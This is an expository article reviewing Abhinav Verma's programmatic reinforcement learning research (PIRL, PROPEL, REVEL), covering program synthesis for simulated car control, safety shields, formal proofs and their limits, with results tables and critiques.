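# Abhinav Verma's programmatic reinforcement learning and the work that followed it

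## Learning policies as programs: the idea and the research programme behind it

Programmatic reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error, and the result is a short computer program that a person can read. The more common method produces a neural network instead. Abhinav Verma, a computer scientist at Pennsylvania State University, developed much of the approach with co-authors between 2018 and 2020 through three systems. PIRL and PROPEL learn programs that drive a simulated car, and REVEL keeps an agent provably safe while it learns. All three are part of a wider effort called neurosymbolic programming, which combines neural networks with the kind of code that human programmers write.

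### Reinforcement learning and neural policies

Suppose a car has to complete laps without leaving the track. In reinforcement learning, the driving software is called the agent. It observes its surroundings through sensors, chooses an action such as steering or accelerating, observes what changed, and occasionally receives a number called a reward. The designer decides what earns reward, for instance distance covered along the track, but doesn't tell the car how to take a bend.

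The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. Verma (2021), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis, defines a policy π as a function from the history of observations and actions so far to the next action, and scores it by the total reward it can expect to collect:

R(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], with γ between 0 and 1.

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest score.

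Deep reinforcement learning represents the policy as a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. This works well because a small change in the weights usually makes a small change in the policy's behaviour, but nobody can read the resulting policy. *Verifiable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning through Program Synthesis* (Verma, 2019) reports a network with three hidden layers of 600 nodes each for one car-driving task. If the layers are fully connected, there are 720,000 weights between the hidden layers alone, and an engineer could not learn why the car braked by looking at any one of them.

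### Policies in a small language

A programmatic policy does the same job as the network but takes the form of code in a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one kind of task. Here, lightly simplified, is a program for the accelerator from Verma's thesis:

```
if TrackPos is between -0.001 and 0.001
then PID controller aiming at an engine-speed reading of 0.44
else PID controller aiming at an engine-speed reading of 0.40
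```

TrackPos is the car's position relative to the axis of the track. The PID controller, a standard device in control engineering, here sets the accelerator using the gap between the current engine speed and its target, a running total of past readings, and the latest change. The program therefore drives the car a little faster in the middle of the track than elsewhere. It uses two of the car's 29 sensors.

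That makes the controllers easier to read, but each one also contains numerical constants, such as 49.79, and a reader cannot tell from the program why those values work. The thesis uses the language itself as its standard for interpretability, which leaves open how well a particular reader would follow a particular program.

Where does such a program come from? Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification or scores well on some objective. A simple version starts from the grammar of the language and applies its rules over and over until complete programs come out, then tests them. The space is enormous, so a person narrows it with a sketch, a grammar that limits the shape of the programs the search may consider. The sketch for the car allows a program to be either a PID controller or an if-then-else choice between two smaller programs, with conditions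 that compare weighted sensor readings to zero. The person who writes it knows that switching between controllers is a sensible way to drive, but not how many controllers to use, when to switch, or what the constants should be. The search has to find those. In symbols, it looks for

e* = argmax R(e), over all programs e that the sketch S allows.

Finding a good program is hard even with a sketch, because a program's behaviour doesn't vary smoothly with its structure. Changing one symbol may make a program that drives well steer straight into a wall. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks efficiently through small adjustments, therefore has no gradient to follow when searching over program structures.

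### Copying a teacher, and proving a property

A direct search over programs must find a well-formed program and, at the same time, discover which actions lead to reward many steps later. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025), an overview of the field by Verma's doctoral supervisor, describes how to separate these problems by first training a neural policy, which does the long-range planning, and then looking for a program that behaves like it. The second step is imitation learning, in which a student policy learns to copy a teacher's actions, and it requires no planning. PIRL took this approach in 2018, as did VIPER, a system by Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama from the same year.

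Plain copying has a well-known weakness. A good teacher keeps the car near the middle of the track, so recordings of its driving contain few examples of a car about to run onto the grass. The student makes a small error, drifts to a place the recordings do not cover, makes a larger error there, and is soon off the road. DAgger, an algorithm that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, deals with this by letting the student drive. It records the states that the student reaches, collects the action the teacher would have taken in each of them, adds these answers to the training data, retrains the student, and goes round again. After a few rounds the data cover the awkward positions that this particular student gets into. The method needs a teacher that can answer thousands of odd questions on demand, which would exhaust a human driver but costs a trained network almost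 nothing. (Whether the network's answers are any good in positions it rarely met in its own training is another matter.)

Once a policy is written as a program, one can try to prove things about it. Test laps show only how the car behaved on those laps, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a system has some property for every input its model covers. The property may concern the policy alone, for example that the steering command never exceeds a set limit whatever the sensors read. It may also concern the car, for example that it never leaves the track, and then the proof also needs equations for how the car moves. If those equations are wrong, the proof is still valid for the modelled car, but the real car may crash.

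Chaudhuri notes that formal methods tend to be efficient only for programs that are small or that split into parts that can be checked separately. Neural networks are not small and do not split up in this way. Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues add in *Neurosymbolic Programming* (2021) that checking even simple properties of a deep network is NP-hard, so the time every known method needs in the worst case grows very quickly with the size of the network. A program of a few lines is much easier to check.

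### The neurosymbolic programming programme

The 2021 monograph is the closest the field has to a founding document. Its six authors are Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas at Austin, Kevin Ellis of Cornell, Oleksandr Polozov and Rishabh Singh of Google, Armando Solar-Lezama of MIT and Yisong Yue of Caltech. They wrote it to survey recent work, define the area and classify its methods.

Chaudhuri and colleagues start their definition from classical program synthesis, which requires a program to satisfy a logical specification exactly. They also allow programs that contain neural networks, and goals that are met only approximately, such as fitting data or earning reward. A learning algorithm in this setting must find both the program's discrete structure and its numerical parameters. The definition is broad enough to include a purely symbolic program if a neural method helped to find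 it, so PIRL's car programs qualify. It excludes Neural Turing Machines, which are networks with a program-like memory, because they cannot be broken down into modules that a person understands.

A network and a program can also share the wheel. Verma's thesis gives a simple formula for such a neurosymbolic policy, where f is the network, π the program and s the current state:

h(s) = [f(s) + λπ(s)] / (1 + λ).

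When λ is zero, the network alone controls the car, and as λ grows the program takes over. Early in training, when the network's steering is close to random, a hand-written rule for following the centre line keeps it from making the worst mistakes. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite 2019 work by Richard Cheng, Verma and others in which this kind of arrangement made results vary less between training runs. They add that overall performance can improve if the hand-written program is reasonably good, since a bad one pulls the car towards bad driving.

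The general approach was not new. In 1990 researchers were already compiling hand-written rules into networks and refining them with data, and a few years later others extracted rules from trained networks. The survey acknowledges that this first wave had limited practical impact. It argues for trying again because datasets are larger, computers are faster, synthesis algorithms are better, and AI is increasingly used where safety and interpretability matter. It is careful to call the benefits "potential".

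The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the work through a project called "Understanding the World Through Code". The grant was $10 million over five years for six universities, with MIT leading Texas, Caltech, Rice, Stanford and Pennsylvania, according to UT Austin's *New Partnership Aims to Demystify Artificial Intelligence "Black Boxes"*. MIT CSAIL's *Solar-Lezama wins Robin Milner Young Researcher Award* names Solar-Lezama as the project's leader. Grantome, a database of public grants, lists the budget period for MIT's share as April 2020 to March 2025.

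The project focused mainly on science. According to the award abstract, it aimed to have learning algorithms produce models that resemble the code scientists write by hand. UT Austin lists four fields of application: organic chemistry, cognitive science, cell biology and the engineering of networked systems such as data centres. The list does not include self-driving cars or safe robots, although the abstract says the techniques should help wherever a model has to meet strong requirements on its behaviour. Verma's work on policies shares the project's methods and several of its people (his thesis thanks Solar-Lezama for the chance to take part), but it applies those methods to an agent that acts, so a mistake can cause a crash rather than just a bad prediction.

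### Verma's position and later work

Verma came to computer science from pure mathematics. He was a doctoral student at Rice University in 2019 and completed his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in August 2021, under Chaudhuri. He then held a postdoctoral position in Thomas Henzinger's group at the Institute of Science and Technology (IST) Austria and later became an assistant professor at Penn State.

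His clearest account of why the work matters is an undated document, apparently from late in the doctorate. Verma, in *Research Statement*, lists four drawbacks of neural models:

- They are hard to interpret, and so hard to audit and debug.
- They are hard to verify formally.
- They are unreliable, to the point that the random starting weights can decide whether training succeeds.
- They lack common-sense knowledge of the task.

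He argues that other researchers mostly work on these problems one at a time, while neurosymbolic models can address all four together. This argument depends mostly on the domain-specific language. People can read it, its programs are compact enough to verify, its building blocks make the learner less likely to settle on erratic solutions, and its designer can build in knowledge of the task.

The argument is coherent, but it demands a lot of whoever designs the language. In the car example, somebody already knew that PID controllers were the right parts. Writing some years later, Chaudhuri counts the choice of specification as one of the field's two main open difficulties, along with the size of the search. He notes that finding the right specification for a domain is not trivial, and that one that is too restrictive can hold learning back. He lists programmatic policies for real-world robots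 among the tasks where the approach applies "in principle but not yet in practice".

Verma calls his goal "trustworthy" AI. In explaining his concerns, he writes that failures of deployed systems have caused deaths and disabilities and reduced public trust, and he cites the "right to explanation" in European data protection law as a sign of what regulators will demand. He appears to have made no public statement on AI alignment or catastrophic risk from advanced AI, or on AI governance beyond such remarks about regulation.

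His other papers from the doctoral years include NEAR (2020), with Ameesh Shah as first author and Yue and Chaudhuri among the co-authors. NEAR searches for a program by filling the gaps in unfinished programs with small neural networks and using the networks' error to judge which program is worth completing. Chaudhuri reports that one short program found this way recognises when laboratory mice are sniffing each other, with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a neural network.

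Since then the symbolic part of Verma's research has largely moved from the policy to the statement of the task. Much of the later work uses linear temporal logic, a notation for requirements that unfold over time, such as "always avoid the grass" or "keep passing the start line forever". *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) shows that ordinary discounted reward can misjudge such goals. In a version of its abstract example adapted to the car, one driving style is certain to lap forever, while another laps twice as fast but has a 40 per cent chance of crashing for good at the start. With γ close to 1, the fast style scores higher because 0.6 × 2 is more than 1, even though only the slow style is sure to meet the requirement to keep lapping forever. The paper proposes eventual discounting, which applies the discount at each visit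 to the goal and ignores the time between visits, so speed no longer raises the score. It proves that the resulting policy comes close to the highest achievable probability of meeting the requirement as γ approaches 1, provided that failing runs do not visit the goal too many times before they fail.

Speed may still matter once a policy meets the requirement. In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) look for the policy that earns the most ordinary reward among those that satisfy the formula. They also reward partial progress around the loop, because a learner rewarded only for completing the loop tends to ignore the formula.

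Verma also worked on guarantees with Henzinger and others from his years in Austria. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) break a task into subtasks of the form "reach this region while avoiding that one". For each subtask, they train a neural policy together with a second function that certifies a minimum probability of success. Combining the subtasks gives a proven minimum probability of success for the whole task, even with random disturbances. The method needs a mathematical model of the system, and they tested a prototype in only one simulated nine-room environment.

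At Penn State, Verma supervises Tanmay Ambadkar, who described his doctoral work on reward and constraints in AIhub's *Extending the reward structure in reinforcement learning* (2026). The two also have a 2026 paper on shielding with Greg Anderson, REVEL's first author, listed in the ML Anthology. Their work on specifications addresses the difficulty that Chaudhuri raised. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) starts from a task description that is correct but too coarse to learn from. In one case, the description sends the agent through an intermediate region that contains an inescapable trap. Their system, AutoSpec, uses failed attempts to identify the part of the region that causes the problem, then removes it. They prove that any behaviour that satisfies the refined description also satisfies the original.

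## PIRL and PROPEL: learning short programs that drive a simulated car

PIRL was Verma's first system for learning a whole policy as a program. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) defines PIRL's task as the search described earlier, which looks for the program with the highest expected reward among those the sketch allows. A program may use past sensor readings as well as current ones, so it can respond to how fast a reading is changing.

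Their main test was TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator, in a practice mode where the car drives alone and the policy controls steering and acceleration. At each moment the reward is

V cos θ − V sin θ − V|p|,

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and p is its distance from the centre line. The car earns reward for speed along the track and loses it for moving sideways or straying from the middle.

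### Reading the learned program

Here is the accelerator program again, now with its arithmetic. The constants come from the 2018 paper, and the thesis prints slightly different ones.

```
if   0.001 - TrackPos > 0  and  0.001 + TrackPos > 0
then 3.97*(0.44 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.44 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
else 3.97*(0.40 - RPM) + 0.01*sum(0.40 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
```

The first line checks whether the car is within 0.001 of the centre line. TORCS measures this position on a scale where −1 and 1 are the edges of the track, so 0.001 is half a centimetre on a track ten metres wide.

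The other two lines are the same PID controller with different targets for the engine speed (RPM). The running total in the second term covers only the last five readings. The third term opposes any change since the previous reading and has by far the largest coefficient. Suppose the car is inside the strip and the engine speed is steady at 0.42. The first term gives 3.97 × 0.02 = 0.08, the others add almost nothing, and the car accelerates gently. If the reading has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the third term contributes −0.49 and the command becomes negative.

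Verma explains in his thesis that the program accelerates if the car is aligned with the track's axis and slows down otherwise. On the sensor's scale, "aligned" means within half a centimetre. A car can stay that close only on a straight, if at all, so the condition probably works as a crude detector of straights.

The accompanying steering program is a single PID controller that moves TrackPos toward zero, without any conditional branch. Neither program uses any information about the bend ahead, so the car corrects its line only after it has started to drift.

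### How NDPS searches

The algorithm that found these programs is Neurally Directed Program Search, or NDPS. It needs a trained neural policy as a teacher, which the paper calls the oracle. For TORCS the oracle came from Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as steering angles. DDPG trains one network to act and another to predict the long-run reward of an action, then adjusts the acting network towards actions that the predictor rates more highly. NDPS then proceeds in five steps:

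1. Let the oracle drive one lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. Generate a pool of programs from the sketch and tune their constants to match the recorded actions. Race them, and keep the one that earns the most reward.
3. Let the current program drive a lap. For every situation it meets, ask the oracle what it would have done, and add the answers to the record.
4. Make variants of the program by deleting parts and regrowing them from the grammar, shortest first. Tune the constants of each variant, and keep the one that imitates the oracle best over the whole record.
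5. Race the new program. If the reward went up, go back to step 3. Otherwise stop and return the previous program.

In step 4 the search minimises the distance

d = Σ ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖,

where e is the program, e_N is the oracle and the sum runs over every recorded history h. The constants come from Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past trials to guess which values are worth trying next. The reward only chooses the starting program and decides when to stop. The choice of starting program matters a great deal, and the paper describes NDPS as quite sensitive to it.

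### Lap times and ablations

Verma and colleagues trained on two tracks, the harder of which is Aalborg. They also ran NDPS with one component removed at a time and allowed twelve hours for each search.

| Policy | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural policy (DDPG) | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without if-then-else | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| NDPS without the oracle | 2:07.09 | no program finished |
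| NDPS without added states | no program finished | no program finished |
| NDPS without the sketch | no program finished | no program finished |

The program is 13 per cent slower than the network on the easier track and 45 per cent slower on Aalborg. The paper acknowledges that its programs perform worse than the neural policies.

Without step 3, the method failed on both tracks, because the drift that DAgger was designed to prevent came back. It failed just as badly without the sketch, because a random program in the full language can almost never drive the car. The method therefore depends heavily on the sketch, which a person wrote.

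The if-then-else mattered much less, saving six seconds on Aalborg and 0.04 seconds on CG-Speedway-1. NDPS is supposed to choose the program with fewer branches when lap times are within a second of each other, yet the published accelerator program for CG-Speedway-1 has a branch, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The programs drove more slowly than the network but steered more smoothly. The standard deviation of their steering commands was 0.13 on CG-Speedway-1, compared with 0.60 for the network, and 0.25 on Aalborg, compared with 0.90.

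The programs also drove farther than the neural network when sensors failed. Verma and colleagues made RPM and TrackPos, the two sensors the programs depend on, fail at random with a probability of 50 per cent. On Aalborg, the program travelled 1,477 metres before crashing and the network travelled 71. On CG-Speedway-1, the distances were 1,976 and 21 metres. When the failure probability was 90 per cent, the program travelled only 200 to 287 metres, still at least ten times as far as the network.

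The most striking result came from tracks not used in training. The program trained on CG-Speedway-1 finished CG track 2 and E-Road, and the one trained on Aalborg finished Alpine 2 and Ruudskogen. The networks crashed on all four. The programs also drove more slowly, which makes unfamiliar bends easier, so the difference may not be due only to their form. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, note that the 2018 results come from only three trained models, and found that networks trained with a reward that encourages more cautious driving can finish these tracks too.

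Outside racing, NDPS had mixed results on three small control games. Its better version passed the standard threshold for MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, it scored 183 points, short of the 195 required. Acrobot has no threshold, and the program scored below the network there.

### What the proofs cover

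Verma and colleagues used automated tools to prove two kinds of property, the first of which is smoothness. If the latest engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, two consecutive accelerator commands differ by less than 0.49. Similarly, two consecutive steering commands differ by less than 0.11 if the latest TrackPos readings change by less than 0.006 in total.

The program is short enough to check the 0.49 by hand. The largest coefficient turns a change of 0.006 into at most 0.29, and the proportional term adds about 0.02. Crossing the edge of the central strip moves the target by 0.04, which adds about 0.16 and brings the total to just under 0.48. Nobody could check the network by hand, and Verma and his co-authors judged it too large for the verification tools of the time. The leading tool, Reluplex, had been tested on networks at most 300 nodes wide, half the width of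 theirs. But 0.49 is a loose limit. The accelerator in TORCS runs from 0 to 1, so the proof still allows a jump of almost half the pedal's travel.

The second property bounds the program's commands. For any engine speed between 0 and 1 and any position on the track, the steering command stays below 101.08 in size and the accelerator command stays between −54.53 and 53.03. Verma and his coauthors call these bounds "not very useful" in TORCS, because the simulator clips commands to a much narrower range. They include the result as a demonstration for environments where such limits might matter.

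These proofs do not show that the car stays on the track, because they cover only the program's arithmetic and include no equations for how the car moves. A program that always steers straight ahead has smooth and bounded output, but the car would still leave the track at the first bend.

There is even less evidence that the programs are interpretable. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability is qualitative and hard to demonstrate by experiment. They argue that the programs are compact and readable by construction, and they print some of them. They did not test whether people could predict what a program would do or find a fault in one.

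### PROPEL: improving the teacher and the program together

NDPS copies a finished network, so it finds a good program only where deep reinforcement learning has already found a good policy. Even then, the network may drive in a way that no short program can reproduce, and the copy is much worse than the original.

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, addressed both problems with PROPEL. Verma and Hoang Le, then at Caltech, contributed equally to the work. Instead of copying one fixed teacher, PROPEL builds a new teacher around the current program in every round:

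- **Update.** Keep the program π fixed and add a neural correction f, so that the combined policy is h(s) = π(s) + λf(s). Train f with DDPG to improve the combined policy. (Here λ is the weight on the network. In the thesis formula given earlier, it was the weight on the program.)
- **Project.** Use h as the teacher and search for the program that imitates it best, again in DAgger-style rounds.

PROPEL then repeats the process with the new program. If the first program drives slowly around the track, the network learns a correction that presses the accelerator harder where that is safe, and the projection searches for new constants or a new branch that captures most of the gain. The network doesn't have to learn to drive from nothing, because the program already keeps the car on the road. Since the teacher is the program plus a correction, it tends to stay close to something a program can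 express.

The paper analyses this loop as a form of mirror descent, a method for minimising a cost when only some solutions are allowed. Each round takes a step downhill as if there were no restriction, then moves to the nearest allowed solution. In the simplest version, which the experiments mainly follow, the two steps are

h_t = π_{t−1} − η∇J(π_{t−1}),

π_t = the program π that minimises ‖π − h_t‖².

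J is the expected total cost of a policy, so lower is better, and η is the step size. Only programs are allowed as solutions.

A program has no useful gradient, so ∇J is defined by treating the policy as a function from states to actions, regardless of how it is written. The gradient describes how the cost would change if the steering command in a given state were slightly larger, even when no small edit to the code would produce that command. The network approximates this gradient. Finding the nearest program is then imitation learning, for which NDPS and similar methods already exist.

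The main theorem limits how far the programs fall short, on average, of the best program π* in the language:

E[(1/T) Σ J(π_t)] − J(π*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β).

The left-hand side is the expected regret, which is the average cost of the programs from all T rounds minus the cost of π*. On the right, σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimates, or how much they vary from sample to sample. The bias β bounds their systematic error, part of which comes from taking gradients through the network. The projection error ε bounds how far each program is from the true nearest one. The O omits constant factors.

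Running PROPEL for more rounds shrinks only the 1/T term, so the bound never falls below roughly σ√ε + β, although errors from different rounds don't accumulate. The variance can also be a serious problem, since σ can grow exponentially with the length of the task in the worst case. The bound measures regret against the best program in the language, so if the language can't express good driving, even a program with small regret won't drive well.

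The theorem also assumes that J is convex over the combined space of programs and networks. Roughly, this means that averaging the actions of two policies must give a policy whose cost is no higher than the average of their costs. Driving can easily violate this assumption. If there is an obstacle in the middle of the road, a car can avoid it by steering left or right, but the average of those two actions drives the car into it.

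In his thesis, Verma accepts that the assumption may be impossible to verify for a given environment, and that one can construct examples where the guarantees fail without it. He believes it usually holds for reasonably expressive languages and typical cost functions, but the obstacle example makes that hard to accept as a general rule. His argument that the analysis can guide design even where the assumption can't be checked seems a better defence. He is less careful in his research statement, where he mentions only the "minimal assumption" that the projection error is bounded.

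### How well PROPEL drives

The 2019 experiments were much more thorough than those of 2018. Verma and colleagues used five tracks, repeated each experiment with 25 random seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in training), and gave DDPG 600 training episodes per track. They also compared PROPEL with VIPER, the 2018 system that copies a network into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about sensor readings that ends in an action. PROPEL can also produce trees, so it appears twice below. Each entry gives the median lap time in seconds and the share of runs that crashed. "Crash" means that more than half of the runs crashed.

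| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written starting program | 312.92 / 0% | 322.59 / 0% | 244.19 / 0% | 340.29 / 0% | 402.89 / 0% |
| DDPG | 78.82 / 24% | 89.71 / 28% | 101.06 / 40% | crash / 68% | crash / 92% |
| NDPS | 108.25 / 24% | 126.80 / 28% | 163.25 / 40% | crash / 68% | crash / 92% |
| VIPER | 83.60 / 24% | 87.53 / 28% | 110.57 / 40% | crash / 68% | crash / 92% |
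| PROPEL, programs | 93.67 / 4% | 119.17 / 4% | 147.28 / 12% | 124.58 / 16% | 256.59 / 16% |
| PROPEL, trees | 78.33 / 4% | 79.39 / 4% | 109.83 / 16% | 118.80 / 24% | 236.01 / 36% |

NDPS and VIPER have exactly the same crash rates as DDPG, as one would expect of methods that copy it. PROPEL's programs beat NDPS's on every track and usually finish the two tracks where DDPG usually fails.

Verma's research statement claims that the published work avoids the four drawbacks of neural networks "without sacrificing performance". These results support that claim if performance means finishing the race, but the readable programs do sacrifice speed. They are 19, 33 and 46 per cent slower than DDPG on the three tracks that it usually finishes. PROPEL's trees do much better, beating DDPG on two of those tracks and losing by 9 per cent on Aalborg. But Verma's thesis describes trees as less interpretable,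 harder to verify and worse at generalising than programs in the richer language. The policies that keep the speed therefore give up some of the promised benefits.

Some of PROPEL's reliability may also have come from its starting program, a hand-written PID controller that was very slow but never crashed. DDPG had no such help. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from a DDPG network instead, its programs crashed on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 with 68 and 92 per cent of seeds, the same rates as DDPG. In practice, PROPEL needs a safe, if clumsy, controller where NDPS needs a good network. That's often an improvement, since engineers have such controllers for many machines, but it makes the comparison with DDPG uneven. A fairer comparison would be with a network that starts from the same controller and is never turned into a program. Verma's thesis reports that a mixed policy of this kind,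 with a suitable weight on the controller, also beats DDPG in TORCS and varies less between runs.

The transfer test was also broader, covering all 20 ways to train on one of the five tracks and race on another. A method counted as finishing if at least half its seeds completed a lap. PROPEL's programs finished in 10 of the 20 cases, its trees in 5 and DDPG's networks in 2. DDPG was faster than the program in both of the cases it finished; in one case it took 91 seconds and the program took 201. No program trained on another track finished Alpine-2, although the NDPS program trained on Aalborg had done so in 2018. The algorithms differ, but the contrast is still a reason not to rely heavily on the three models from 2018. Verma and colleagues say that PROPEL's generalisation leaves much room for improvement.

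They also proved a smoothness property for one of PROPEL's accelerator programs, which has the same shape as the 2018 program but a central strip eleven times as wide. They showed that if the engine-speed readings change by less than 0.003 in total, consecutive commands differ by less than 0.63. Z3, a widely used automatic solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, finished the proof in 0.49 seconds.

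## REVEL: proving safety while the agent is still learning

The proofs for PIRL and PROPEL concern the arithmetic of a finished program, so they offer no protection while the car is still learning. That hardly matters in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but a real car or robot needs safe exploration, which means avoiding unsafe states during training as well as afterwards. Greg Anderson, Verma, Isil Dillig and Chaudhuri addressed this problem in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020). Their system, REVEL, pairs a neural network with a simple symbolic policy and lets the network act only when its action provably cannot lead to harm.

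### Shields before REVEL

The symbolic policy in such a pair is called a shield, and the idea is older than REVEL. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before learning starts, using a safety requirement written in temporal logic and a coarse, finite-state model of the environment. They treat control as a game in which the environment moves, the controller responds, and the controller loses if play ever reaches an unsafe state. Solving the game gives the set of states from which the controller can always avoid losing, and the shield keeps the learner inside that set. For a car heading for a cliff, the set excludes states where the car is still on solid ground but can no longer stop in time.

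The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the action the learner chooses and replace it only if it is unsafe. Both methods work with almost any learning algorithm.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer model continuous motion with equations and use a theorem prover to show that a controller is safe if the equations are right. The controller leaves some choices open, such as whether to accelerate or coast, and the learner looks for the best of the verified options. A second check compares each observed movement with the equations. If the two disagree, the proof no longer applies, and the learner may try any action. Fulton and Platzer also experiment with rewarding the learner for returning to states that the equations describe well.

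Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, start at the other end, with a network that has finished training. They search for a simple program that imitates it, much as NDPS does, but accept only a program they can prove safe. Their running example is a pendulum balanced upright, which starts within 20 degrees of vertical and must never reach 90. The program they found applies a push of

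−12.05η − 5.87ω,

where η is the angle and ω is how fast it is changing. The proof rests on an inductive invariant, a set of safe states that contains every starting state and that the pendulum can never leave while the program is in control. After that the network controls the pendulum as long as its next action keeps the pendulum inside the invariant, and the program takes over otherwise. In their simulations of the pendulum the program never had to. All this protects only the finished network, though, so training still has to happen somewhere that failures are harmless.

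### REVEL's rule

REVEL uses the same kind of handover from the first step of training, and it replaces the shield as the network improves. It needs a worst-case model P#(s, a), which gives every state that could follow if the agent takes action a in state s. With f for the network, g for the shield and φ for the invariant, the combined policy is

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise.

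The network gets its way if every possible next state lies in the invariant. Otherwise the shield acts.

The safety proof is a short induction. The agent starts inside φ. If the network acts, the check has already shown that the next state is in φ. If the shield acts, the next state is in φ because φ is an invariant for the shield. The agent therefore never leaves φ, which contains no unsafe states. The proof does not depend on f, so an untrained network is as safe as a good one, although it will collect less reward.

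That is why REVEL never has to verify a neural network. It checks one action in one state, which is easy, whereas verifying the network would mean covering every state it might encounter. Anderson, Verma and their co-authors tried to verify a network on one of their simpler tasks using Marabou, a leading tool for the job, and had no proof after half an hour. Training needs thousands of such proofs, and at half an hour each, a thousand would take about three weeks.

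They do have to verify the shield, so they restrict it to piecewise linear policies, which divide the states into regions and apply one linear formula in each. Training then repeats three steps, in a version of PROPEL's mirror descent:

- **Lift.** Train a network to imitate the current shield, and combine the two by the rule above. Slides on Anderson's website, *Safe and Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, justify this step by noting that neural networks are universal approximators, so a large enough network can come as close to the shield as needed.
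- **Update.** Let the combined policy act, and adjust the network to earn more reward. The shield and the invariant stay as they were, so the agent remains safe.
- **Project.** Search for a piecewise linear policy that imitates the improved combination and that the verifier can prove safe. This becomes the next shield.

The new shield is safe in at least the states the old one covered. REVEL then gradually widens the invariant until the verifier can no longer prove it. The update step treats every action as the network's, even those the shield took, which biases the gradient.

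### A worked example

Here is an invented example that is small enough to check by hand. A cart sits at position x on a line and moves according to

x′ = x + a + w,

where a is the action and w is a gust of wind between −0.1 and 0.1. The cart starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and any position beyond −1 or 1 is unsafe. The shield is a = −0.5x, which halves the distance to the centre. From anywhere in [−0.8, 0.8] it brings the cart within 0.4 of the centre, and the wind adds at most 0.1. The cart stays in the interval, so the interval is an invariant.

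Suppose the cart is at 0.6 and the network chooses +0.05. The cart will land between 0.55 and 0.75, so the shield allows the action. If the network chooses +0.15, the cart could land between 0.65 and 0.85. Part of that range is outside the invariant, so the shield acts instead and pushes the cart back by 0.3.

But +0.15 was harmless. The cart would have been safe even at 0.85, and one more step of the shield would have brought it back to 0.525 or less. The interval [−1, 1] is also an invariant for this shield, since the shield and the wind together leave the cart at most 0.6 from the centre. With this wider invariant, the network's action at this position can be anything up to +0.3, instead of +0.1. The difference could decide whether the agent learns the task, because if the reward is at 0.95, a network confined to [−0.8, 0.8] will never collect it.

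Recomputing the invariant is enough in this example, but harder tasks may also need a better shield. A shield that can only stand still limits the network to states where standing still is safe.

### Ten control tasks

Anderson, Verma and their co-authors tested REVEL on ten simulated tasks, including a pendulum, adaptive cruise control and robots that have to get past obstacles. REVEL never violated a safety requirement, while DDPG and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) each did so on eight of the tasks. DDPG's failures are unsurprising because it has no safety mechanism. CPO is a stronger baseline because it is designed to keep the expected amount of unsafe behaviour below a limit, but it has to learn from experience which actions are dangerous. REVEL has a worst-case model from the start, so the comparison mostly shows the value of having that model.

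Comparing REVEL with a shield that never changes is a better test of what REVEL contributes, because both methods have the model. REVEL earned more reward than the static shield on four tasks, so updating the shield helped on fewer than half of those tested. The updates took about 87 per cent of training time on eight tasks. A typical run lasted eight to ten hours on a six-core desktop computer, which would leave little more than an hour for training the network itself.

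Early in training, the shield sometimes acted as much as 20 per cent of the time. By the end it usually didn't act at all, presumably because the network had learned that triggering it lowers the reward.

### The reviewers' objections

The paper's NeurIPS reviewers raised three main concerns in their published reviews (2020): REVEL needs a worst-case model, someone has to build the first shield by hand, and the method may not scale to complicated tasks. One reviewer called it "very unrealistic" to assume that a worst-case model is available for real-world problems.

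Anderson, Verma and their co-authors replied that no formal proof about future states is possible without a worst-case model, and that earlier formal methods needed one too. They added that the model only needs to contain limits. For cruise control, those limits are how hard the cars can brake and accelerate, and the model doesn't need to describe how their drivers behave. This is a good answer for cars on a road, but it is less convincing for a robot hand or a crowded street, where it is hard to write down every possible next state. A model loose enough to be certainly true might leave the network with no permitted actions.

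The first shield was less of a problem in the experiments, where the researchers wrote trivial ones, such as a shield for the obstacle task that never moves the robot. They could say less about scaling. The amount of computation depends on the number of regions in the piecewise linear shield, which the user controls, and on verification tools, which were improving. A reviewer had pointed out that tasks with many state variables may need a great many regions, and the ten tasks tested don't settle whether they do.

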